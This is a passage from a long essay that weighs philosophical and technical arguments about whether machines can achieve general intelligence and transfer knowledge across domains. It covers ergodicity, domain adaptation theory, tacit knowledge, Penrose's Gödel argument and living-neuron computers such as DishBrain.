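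The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes the seven features the book attributes to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts as it develops. It has many kinds of parts, which interact in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps moving. It is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start can make a large difference later. It is also non-ergodic, and the formal argument in the 2026 paper relies on this feature.

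Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they count language models among these. But they say nobody can have a model that covers all of such a system's behaviour accurately enough to build a machine that could do the same job.

### Two averages that disagree

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. If X(t) is the value of some quantity at time t, this means that

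(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. In the long run a molecule spends as much time in one part of the bottle as in any other part of the same size, so following a single molecule gives the same picture as locating all of them at one moment. Shaking or heating the bottle upsets this.

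Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). A gambler repeatedly stakes all her wealth on a coin toss. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over a long run, a single gambler gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

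Suppose a very large number of gamblers each start with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but the median gambler has 52 cents and only about one in seven is ahead. After 1,000 rounds, fewer than one in 5,000 is ahead. The average keeps rising because a few gamblers have enormous fortunes.

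### What past data can guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a related problem. Training lowers the empirical risk, which is the average penalty on the training examples. Users care about the true risk, which is the average penalty over all the cases that could come up, weighted by how likely each one is:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where ℓ is the penalty and (x, y) is a case drawn from a distribution D.

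A polling firm faces the same problem when it estimates a country's opinion from a sample. If the examples are independent random draws from D, an estimate from a large sample is unlikely to be far off. Suppose the penalty is always between 0 and 1, and someone tests a finished network on n new examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured risk differs from the true risk by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 test examples, the chance that the two differ by more than two percentage points is below one in 1,000.

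This guarantee covers only cases from the same distribution. The margin of error for a poll of France doesn't apply to Japan. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't hold across domains, so the standard guarantee for classifiers doesn't either. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep producing new kinds of cases, so the data a system receives in use will always differ from its training data. They conclude that nobody can take an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

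They are right that the guarantee lapses under distribution shift. But a model can still succeed without it, just as the French poll might happen to be right about Japan.

Their step from non-ergodicity to distribution shift is weaker. The coin game is non-ergodic, yet every toss has the same odds and payoffs. A program that had watched a few thousand tosses could estimate both and work out that the typical gambler will end up with almost nothing. In the slides for *Time, for a change* (2012), Peters himself distinguishes two senses of ergodicity. In the physicist's sense, the average over time equals the average over possible histories. In an economist's sense, the laws of a process don't change in time. The coin game is ergodic only in the second sense.

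Distribution shift can also occur in ergodic systems. A program that learned to recognise birds from photographs taken in June may do badly in January, when the trees are bare. Training it on a few years of photographs would have prevented this, because the seasons repeat regularly.

Landgrebe and Smith have said that any one of the seven features is enough to make a system complex. By that standard the coin game is complex, yet two lines of arithmetic can model it. In the 2026 paper they warn that the game doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, and the definition of ergodicity adds little to it. The world must also have some patterns that carry over from one situation to another, because otherwise people couldn't transfer knowledge either.

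### When learning does carry over

Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which what a program learns in one domain still works in another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use the example of a spam filter trained on one group of people's email that has to work for a new user. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs (the mix of messages someone receives) together with a rule that gives the right answers (which messages are spam). The filter learns in a source domain S and has to perform in a target domain T.

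Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgments. Let H be the set of filters that the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The left-hand side, ε_T(h), is the share of the new user's messages that the filter gets wrong. The terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), the share of the original group's messages that it gets wrong.
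- d̂, a measure of how different the two streams of mail look to filters of this kind. Take any two filters in H, and compare how often they disagree about the original group's mail with how often they disagree about the new user's. The largest gap that any pair produces, doubled, is d̂. Nobody has to label the messages to estimate it, because only the disagreements count.
- The square-root term, which allows for estimating d̂ from a sample of m messages from each domain. It shrinks as m grows. The number v, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible H is. It is the size of the largest set of messages that the filters in H can sort into spam and non-spam in every possible way.
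- λ, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single filter in H can achieve.

Suppose a filter gets 3% of the original mail wrong. The rate at which any two filters disagree differs by at most 4 percentage points between the two streams, so ½d̂ is 4%. Some filter in H would get 1% of each stream wrong, so λ is at most 2%. If the samples are large enough to ignore the square-root term, the first filter will get at most 3 + 4 + 2 = 9% of the new user's messages wrong.

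A large λ means that no single filter works well for everybody. If the new user is a pharmacist who wants the messages about cheap pills that everyone else throws away, no amount of training on other people's mail will produce a good filter for her. Some engineers try to reduce d̂ by training a network to represent the two domains so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this may not be enough when no single hypothesis has a low error in both domains. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) adds that such methods also change λ, so lowering d̂ may raise λ.

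If the pharmacist marks a few messages herself, the filter can train on both sets of mail, giving weight α to hers and 1 − α to the rest. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reduces the allowance for differences between the domains from ½d + λ to (1 − α)(½d + λ), where d is the true value that d̂ estimates. The drawback is that her few messages are a small sample. Still, a system that keeps learning after a shift depends less on how closely the new domain resembles the old one.

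The theorem contradicts Landgrebe and Smith's statement that generalising depends on training and deployment data coming from the same distribution. The two can have different distributions if some rule works in both domains and the distributions don't look too different to the learner.

However, the theorem doesn't prove that AI systems will transfer what they learn. With v = 100, a million messages from each domain and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is already about 0.22. A network with billions of weights is so flexible that this term will usually exceed 1, which puts the limit on the error rate above 100% and so rules nothing out. Transfer can also succeed where the theorem doesn't guarantee it, as it did between the pit lane and the hospital.

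### Brains have no guarantee either

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a brain has no sample of the future, so it has no better statistical guarantee about new situations than a network does. If brains handle new situations anyway, a physical system can do so without such a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical, and describe their position as a strict materialism, so they need some other reason why a computer couldn't do the same.

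Brains also get a great deal of preparation. Landgrebe and Smith's book describes *One Boy's Day*, a 1951 study that takes about 450 pages to record what a seven-year-old called Raymond did in a small Kansas town on 26 April 1949, and the setting of each action. They use it to show how many changing environments a machine would have to deal with. But Raymond had learned to deal with them in seven years, a finite sample in which no day was identical to that one. Evolution had also been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before he was born.

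Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain is itself a complex system, whereas a computer only carries out a model that people have supplied. Evolution is a problem for this argument because it produced brains without any model of them. Training a neural network resembles evolution in one respect, since programmers can obtain useful behaviour without first writing equations for it. Landgrebe and Smith would object that evolution happened within an immense complex system that nobody knows how to reproduce. That may be a good reason to doubt that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, but it is no reason to think that they must be able to predict an intelligent system before they can build one.

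The word "model" causes some of the trouble. A trained network is a mathematical object, so a computer that runs it is in one sense running a model, but it needn't be a model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge in their book that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, generated strategies that were absent from the examples its engineers supplied. The engineers didn't have to predict what a human player's brain would do. Landgrebe and Smith say that this method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. They have a point, since nobody can write down the rules of a playground, but this objection is about the world, not about modelling brains.

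One can often act well in a system without being able to predict it. Turbulence is one of the book's main examples of something that mathematics can't adequately handle. A thermostat keeps a room full of turbulent air at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it. The book also warns that the results of an approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. That rules out long forecasts. But if an error doubles every hour, someone who takes a fresh measurement every hour never has to deal with more than one doubling. (Looking after a child is obviously harder than heating a room, but parents don't do it by forecasting the whole afternoon either.)

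Simon argues that people deal with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets using flawed approximations, including computer models. If that counts as coping, flawed approximations are enough. If it doesn't, people don't cope with these systems, and a machine doesn't have to cope with them to match people. He also points out that predicting where a particular hurricane will come ashore is much harder than building a simulation that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Copying one person's mind might require the accuracy of such a prediction, but an AGI would only need human-level intelligence.

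Simon also doubts that complexity is beyond computers. A network's weights keep changing during training and can get stuck in one region of possible values without ever exploring the rest, so training is itself non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith deny that such examples are real complex systems, and say that a program's output can only resemble a complex system's to some extent. But the quality of the output is what matters for knowledge transfer.

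### Cannot, or cannot yet?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the argument confuses two meanings of "cannot". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes a logical "cannot", meaning that no mathematical method for modelling complex systems could exist, from an epistemic one, meaning that nobody knows of such a method now. Landgrebe and Smith claim the logical kind. They define mathematical impossibility as the absence of a solution for reasons of mathematics alone, and give the halting problem as an example. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve it. Rapaport finds no similar proof in the book, but rather a survey of methods that have failed and phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model", which leave room for unknown types.

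Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling complex systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. The comparison with perpetual motion gives their argument little support, because no known law rules out AGI in the way that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion machines.

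Rapaport is right that they have not proved their claim, though this doesn't show that it is false. They could fall back on the weaker claim that nobody has a promising proposal for modelling complex systems and that none is likely to appear. But that would be a forecast, and the performance of actual machines would be evidence for or against it.

Rapaport also argues that they set the standard too high. For self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability that a mathematical proof provides. People don't drive that reliably, and Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents people and self-driving cars have. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it. He thinks partial models may even be necessary, because a creature that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

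Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody understands how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to build a machine that could do it, even roughly. They deny that they are asking for perfection, and this argument is better than the one about perfect models. But engineers don't always need to understand the natural version of what they are building. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's observation that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

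Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. They could fairly ask him what other method would produce AGI. In 2023 he didn't think that language models would. He expected AGI to need a combination of machine learning and hand-written programs for common sense.

The book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine would master language, because every remark in a conversation changes the context for the next one and nobody can collect representative examples. After a few exchanges, they said, there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. The same is true of games of Go after a few moves, yet computers play Go well. A learner doesn't need an example of every case if the cases have enough in common.

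In a 2024 paper, Smith lists "language production and interpretation" with chess and Go among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI has already succeeded. He and Landgrebe would presumably distinguish this from mastering language, and he still describes every conversation as a complex system. He also writes that nothing in their arguments has changed since ChatGPT appeared. But if a machine can produce and interpret language without representative data on conversations, the lack of such data is not the obstacle they took it to be.

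### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Smith's 2024 paper puts more weight on physical and practical tasks. It takes several from a list by the psychologist Gary Marcus, including driving off-road across streams and around fallen trees, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, and babysitting in an unfamiliar home. Marcus offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet that AI would not manage them by the end of 2025, but Musk didn't take it.

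Such tasks depend on what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that". The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but can't fully put into words. For example, English speakers effortlessly use one "th" sound in "this" and another in "thing", but few are aware of the difference.

Hubert Dreyfus based his early criticism of AI on this sort of knowledge. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, took up the idea again in 2020. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, endorses Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI and summarises Dreyfus's point as that computers have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. He borrows an example from Landgrebe and Smith's book about how long a pause in conversation should last. The right length differs between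 a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it changes again if the other person is looking at a phone.

The computer scientist Peter Denning's book *Turing's Mistake* centres on tacit knowledge. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can process only what someone has encoded in a physical form that it can recognise, and he argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record common sense in a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says were still not enough to make expert systems into experts.

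Cyc is good evidence that people can't write down everything they know, but they don't have to in order to train a network. A speech program can learn the two "th" sounds from recordings even if neither the speakers nor the programmers have noticed the difference. Smith describes how Polanyi's trainee radiologists gradually learn to see structures in X-rays by looking at them while an expert comments. Pictures with an expert's comments are also a standard kind of training data. According to Fjelland, the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a similar reply to Dreyfus, suggesting that his book *What Computers Can't Do* should have been about what rule-based logical systems without learning can't do.

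Denning concedes that artificial neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that can't be expressed in words. He still claims that a machine's tacit knowledge will be alien to us and will fall short of human general intelligence, but he would need other evidence for that.

Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that nobody could ever provide suitable training data for practical intelligence, which they describe as operating below the level of consciousness. But people can record what they do unconsciously. Hardly anyone knows how they keep their balance when they walk, but a camera can film them doing it. Video shows where a violinist's bow goes but not how hard she presses, which sensors can measure. Engineers can also steer a robot's arms through a task and record the angle of each joint and the force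 at each finger, which gives them data on a skill that nobody has described. Such recordings take much more work to collect than text does, so the shortage of data is a serious practical problem, but one that more work could reduce.

A learner also doesn't have to get everything from recordings. A child who had watched a thousand hours of cycling would still have to learn the rest by trying, and a robot can practise too, through reinforcement learning. Fjelland and Denning believe that some skills require a body, and they may well be right, but a robot has one. It doesn't have a childhood among people, though, and text and video are a poor substitute for some of what children learn that way. Rapaport recalls Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that people might educate a machine as they do a child.

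Denning argues that a robot without a biological body could never grasp how a violinist feels when she plays beautifully. That may be true, but it matters for skill only if the feeling affects the playing. Perhaps she lingers on a note because the phrase moves her. A robot with nothing that had the same effect on its playing would then play worse, and listeners could hear the difference in a blind test.

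## The argument that living material does what silicon cannot

Denning thinks that a violinist's body gives her something a robot can't have. Other writers claim more generally that the brain's material gives people abilities that a silicon computer will lack. On the boldest version of this claim, the brain relies on physics that no computer can reproduce. On a more moderate version, the brain computes, but in a way that can't be separated from its material. On the most cautious version, a computer could do what the brain does, but only with impossible amounts of energy and equipment. There is also some direct evidence from experiments in which researchers grow living neurons on a chip and see what they learn.

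### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The boldest version starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem, which the philosopher John Lucas thought separated people from machines. A theorem-proving computer follows a formal system. If that system is consistent and powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a truth that the computer can't prove but a human mathematician can see. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), by the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, sets out Penrose's version and uses it against AI.

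Penrose's version is about computations that never stop. A search for an odd number that is the sum of n even numbers will go on forever, and a mathematician can see why, since even numbers always add up to an even number. Suppose that a program called A contained every method mathematicians have for recognising such cases. Number all the computations that take a single whole number n as input: C₀(n), C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on. Given p and n, A tries to establish that Cₚ(n) never stops, and A itself stops only if it succeeds. Suppose too that A is sound, meaning that it never reaches a false conclusion. The argument then goes as follows:

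1. If A(p, n) stops, then Cₚ(n) never stops.
2. This also holds when p and n are the same number, so if A(n, n) stops, then Cₙ(n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it must be somewhere in the list. Call its position k. Then A(n, n) is the same computation as Cₖ(n).
4. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as Cₖ(k).
5. By step 2, if A(k, k) stops, then Cₖ(k) never stops. But these are one and the same computation, so if it stopped, it would also never stop. It therefore never stops.
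6. Since A(k, k) never stops, A never reports that Cₖ(k) runs forever.

Anyone who has followed these steps knows that Cₖ(k) runs forever, but A can't establish this, even though A was supposed to contain all the methods that mathematicians have. Penrose concludes that no program could contain them all, and that conscious thinking has a "noncomputational ingredient". He looked for this ingredient in physics that nobody has yet worked out, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he proposed that it involves quantum processes in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

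The standard reply is that people don't know that their own reasoning is sound. Step 5 depends on A never making a mistake. Without that assumption, the argument proves only that *if* A is sound, Cₖ(k) never stops, and a program can work that out too. To drop the "if", mathematicians would have to know that a program containing all their methods was free of error. Nobody has seen such a program, and it would probably be far too complicated to check. Mathematicians have been wrong about the soundness of their methods before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it contradicted itself.

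Penrose claims that mathematicians would eventually discover any faulty method in A. He may be right, but until they find out whether a method is faulty, they don't know that it is sound.

Penrose's precise conclusion is that mathematicians don't find out what is true by a *knowably* sound procedure. Bishop mentions that Penrose was struck that none of the commentators in one collection disputed this. They had little reason to, because someone who thinks the brain runs an algorithm can accept the conclusion and add that the algorithm sometimes goes wrong, or that it is sound but nobody can know that it is. Penrose has further arguments against this reply, about whether natural selection or engineers could have produced such an algorithm, but Bishop leaves them aside. Bishop also quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who observed that logicians don't all agree on exactly where the fallacy lies.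 That is a reason to be cautious about saying where the argument fails, but it still needs a premise that nobody has established.

Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that life is necessary. If the brain uses some non-computable physical process, engineers might one day build a lifeless device that uses the same process. It's also unclear what the argument has to do with transferring knowledge between domains. A program that can't settle one specially constructed statement about itself might still detect that a hospital handover resembles a pit stop.

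### Understanding and transfer

Bishop argues that no computation can understand anything. He treats AGI as the problem of getting machines to understand, which for him includes applying knowledge from one domain seamlessly in another. He therefore concludes that computers will remain unable to transfer knowledge seamlessly.

Besides Penrose's argument, he relies on John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. It tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program is in the same position, Searle says, since it too only matches symbols by their shape. (Bishop's third argument is about sensation. If running a program were enough for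 consciousness, he says, then a rock would be conscious too, because one can match the successive states of a rock to the steps of any program run.)

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the room as a whole understands Chinese, but for transfer it matters more that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone outside asks in Chinese what a heart unit could learn from motor racing, the room gives a sensible answer. It can therefore apply knowledge from one domain in another, whether or not anything in it understands. Bishop could reply that no real rule book would ever be good enough, but he would need a separate argument for that, because a good enough rule book is already assumed in the Chinese room.

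Bishop gives examples of machines failing. Apple's assistant Siri failed to detect the error in a request to put a litre of books on a shopping list. An image classifier mistook a 3D-printed toy turtle with a subtly altered surface for a rifle from every angle tested. These were real weaknesses, but they belonged to particular systems built before 2021, while Bishop's conclusion is about every possible computation.

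### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a more moderate view. They accept that brains compute but deny that they do so in anything like the way a laptop does. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) carries their own statement of the theory, which they call biological computationalism. It gives brain computation three defining features:

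- It is hybrid. Discrete events and continuous changes affect each other. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but the voltages and chemical concentrations that lead it to fire vary smoothly.
- It is "scale-inseparable". In a computer, one can say where the program ends and the hardware begins. In a brain, causes run from single ion channels (pores in the cell membrane) to whole-brain activity and back, and any change to the material changes the computation.
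- It is metabolically grounded. The brain is always short of energy, and this affects what it can represent and how it learns.

Milinkovic and Aru describe some of the biology behind this in a recorded talk, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. Some neurons never fire and instead pass on a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a series of spikes and uses less energy. Neurons also affect one another through electric fields, without any direct connection. The branches that receive a neuron's incoming signals are sensitive to the order in which those signals arrive, whereas a unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs. The brain also has no equivalent of a digital computer's instruction set, the fixed list of basic operations that allows the same program to run on chips with different circuits.

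From this they conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", and that its computation may not be equivalent to a Turing machine's. "Equivalent" could mean that the two work the same way, which they obviously don't, or that a Turing machine can produce any result a brain can, which the three features don't disprove. Weather forecasters use digital computers to approximate the continuous flow of air by calculating in small steps, and smaller steps give a closer approximation. Neurons are noisy, so a brain can't depend on differences much finer than its own noise. Interactions across many scales make a simulation require a lot of computation, but they don't put it beyond a Turing machine.

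Milinkovic and Aru would say that approximating a process isn't the same as having it. That difference may matter for consciousness, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a good enough approximation would do for transferring knowledge across domains. If a simulated engineer suggested a way to mend a leaking roof, the owner could use the suggestion.

Their theory is about consciousness. They say their argument isn't "biology or nothing", and that a machine made of some new material might be conscious. They describe the three features as at best necessary for consciousness, and probably not sufficient. They also grant that current AI systems approximate functions "often with impressive generalization", which counts against using their theory to show that such systems can't generalise.

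That conclusion would need a further premise, such as that carrying knowledge between unlike domains requires consciousness. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues that consciousness and intelligence are independent, partly on the ground that all living people are conscious but differ in intelligence. This is a weak reason, because a sample in which everyone is conscious can't show how well anyone would think without consciousness.

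Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also hold that consciousness and intelligence are separate in principle. But they add that the features various theories treat as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs. This overlap could be read as support for the missing premise, or it could equally mean that a machine that transferred knowledge well would become a better candidate for consciousness by doing so. Chandaria and colleagues suggest something closer to the second reading.

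The other possibility is that transfer depends directly on hybrid, scale-inseparable, energy-limited computation, and not on consciousness. Milinkovic and his colleagues measured how tightly small-scale and large-scale activity are linked in the brain, and found a stronger link in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. People in those unconscious states don't solve problems either, so the link might be related to ability as well as to consciousness. But this is only a correlation, and being awake differs from sleep and anaesthesia in many other ways.

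*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully explained why these features should constitute consciousness rather than just accompany it in animals. The same objection would apply to a claim that these features explain generalisation, because brains also have features, such as warmth, that nobody thinks explain how people see analogies. Better evidence would come from building two systems that differed in only one of the proposed features, training them identically, and testing both in a new domain.

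### What it would cost to copy a brain

Chirimuuta's argument is more practical. She calls a system practically medium-independent if it meets two conditions. First, some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon in place of living cells. Second, that description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. She thinks digital computers meet both conditions, since engineers could build slower ones from other kinds of component. She thinks the brain does not, because a description simple enough to run on a chip leaves out too much of what the brain does, and a description that includes the chemistry cannot feasibly run on one.

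Chirimuuta bases this argument on how brains must have evolved, and illustrates it with people signalling with their arms. An arm that can only be up or down conveys one bit of information. If the arm can point at any angle and an observer can distinguish 16 angles, it conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much as four arms that can only be up or down. But a slight wobble may then change the message. The richer code also depends on an arm's ability to point at many angles, so it would be hard to reproduce with, say, a lamp that is either on or off.

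Digital computers are like the arm that is only up or down. They leave most of what their material could do unused, and they need extra energy to stop the unused properties from interfering, for example to run fans that keep the circuits cool. This design makes them precise and easy to reprogram. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved to waste so much energy. The human brain already accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. So natural selection reused chemical pathways that cells already had. Most signalling in the brain happens through local reactions that use little energy. Electrical spikes use more, and they carry messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

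This plausibly explains why brains use so little energy. The computing cluster that Chirimuuta compares with a brain uses about as much energy in an hour and a half as the brain uses in 20 years. But every child has to learn from the beginning, whereas engineers can easily copy a trained network.

A machine may not have to copy the brain to match its abilities. A slide rule multiplies two numbers by adding two lengths marked on a logarithmic scale. It depends on the physical properties of its material, much as Chirimuuta says the brain does. Simulating a slide rule molecule by molecule would take an enormous amount of computing, even to multiply 3 by 4, but a pocket calculator can do the multiplication on a tiny battery because it uses a different method. Chirimuuta's argument is a good one against simulating the brain in that kind of detail. To rule out machines that use a different method,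 she would have to show that the brain's way of transferring knowledge is the only practical one, and she doesn't claim to have shown this.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much detail a model of the brain needs. Chirimuuta points out that artificial networks leave out the chemistry that governs how connections between neurons change, and learn at very different rates from animals. But she also cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of a piece of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. She notes that today's deep-learning models arguably depend on their hardware too, since they are feasible only on specialised chips. If efficient systems in general depend on their materials, such dependence isn't special to living things.

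### Neurons that play Pong

If living tissue is especially good at learning, neurons might show some of that ability outside a body. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultured brain cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Several of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that now sells computers containing neurons.

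Each culture was a single layer of roughly a million cells, taken from the brains of mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes sent pulses to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, indicated its distance from the paddle. The computer compared other regions of the chip and moved the paddle up or down depending on which was more active.

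The cells also needed some form of feedback other than points. Kagan and colleagues drew on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, every sensory electrode delivered the same brief, regular pulse. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid misses.

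The main experiment compared 239 sessions in which living cultures played the game with 160 control sessions. In some of the controls, living cultures moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball. In others, the chip held only nutrient fluid, and in the rest, random noise from a computer moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received the ball's position and the feedback had significantly longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of the 20-minute sessions than in the first five. The human cells started out worse than most of the other groups but finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells, and both finished ahead of all the controls.

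A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures got random stimulation, others got silence, and for a third group the ball bounced back and the game continued. Only the cultures that got random stimulation improved over time. The third group still received the ball's position, so information about the game alone wasn't enough to produce improvement.

These careful controls make it hard to dismiss the result as a side effect of electrical stimulation. But the effect was modest. By one measure, the number of rallies with more than three hits, the human cultures did significantly better than only the random-noise players. The word "sentience" in the title is also misleading, because Kagan and colleagues use it to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't imply feeling anything. Although the cells were alive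 and had a metabolism, the experimenters decided what counted as success.

The most important result for transfer is that the learning didn't last, because knowledge that is gone by the next day can't help with a new task then. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. The researchers suggest that this is because cells from the cortex aren't specialised for long-term memory.

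### Faster learners than software?

Cortical Labs tells customers that its neurons need minimal training data. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*. They compared DishBrain cultures with three well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. An average culture got through about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so each algorithm got 70. The researchers trained 150 separate networks with each algorithm.

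They also gave the algorithms three kinds of input, in case too much information slowed them down. One was a picture of the game, 40 pixels by 40, another was four numbers for the positions of the ball and paddle, and the last was two numbers for the ball. Whichever input the algorithms had, the cultures averaged the most hits per rally, and only the cultures improved significantly on that measure between the first five minutes and the last 15. But when the algorithms that used the picture trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures.

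The neurons learned more from 70 rallies, but the software eventually played better. The neurons' early lead is less impressive than it sounds. The networks started from random weights, and nobody would expect deep reinforcement learning to get far in 70 attempts. Evolution had already given the neurons ways of adjusting their connections. A fairer opponent might have been a network that had already trained on other games.

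The two smaller inputs weren't an ideal test either. The networks that used them had no hidden layers, the intermediate layers that let a network combine its inputs in complicated ways. In the four-number version, the networks received only the change in each position since the previous frame. These changes show which way the ball and paddle are moving, but not whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

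Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that matching biological learning in software may require different algorithms, or even a different substrate. One of their additional tests supports the first possibility. They wrote a program based on the theory that had inspired the feedback in DishBrain, and it learned faster than the standard algorithms, although it was sensitive to its settings. The program ran on an ordinary computer, so at least some of the gap was due to the method of learning rather than the material.

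### Neuron computers for sale

Cortical Labs has since turned DishBrain into a product, the CL1, which combines a chip, human neurons and the equipment to keep the neurons alive. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began operating at the National University of Singapore's medical school. A site in Melbourne already had 120, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026).

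Reports disagree on how many neurons the Singapore machine contains. Nexithon Technologies gives about 200,000 per unit, which would make 4 million in the rack. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the rack, or 800,000 per unit. The neurons survive for about six months, so any skill a culture acquires will be lost unless someone finds a way to move it to the next one. A trained artificial network is easy to copy because it is a list of numbers.

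The case for buying such a machine is mostly about energy. The company says that each unit draws about 25 watts (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). That is little for a computer but more than a human brain uses, even though a brain has about 86 billion neurons, at least 100,000 times as many as a CL1. Much of the 25 watts presumably goes on electronics and life support. Still, putting living neurons into a machine doesn't automatically make it as efficient as a brain. Nexithon Technologies noted that, as of October 2026, no published benchmark supported the energy claim. Such a benchmark would have to compare the energy a CL1 and a conventional chip use to do the same job equally well.

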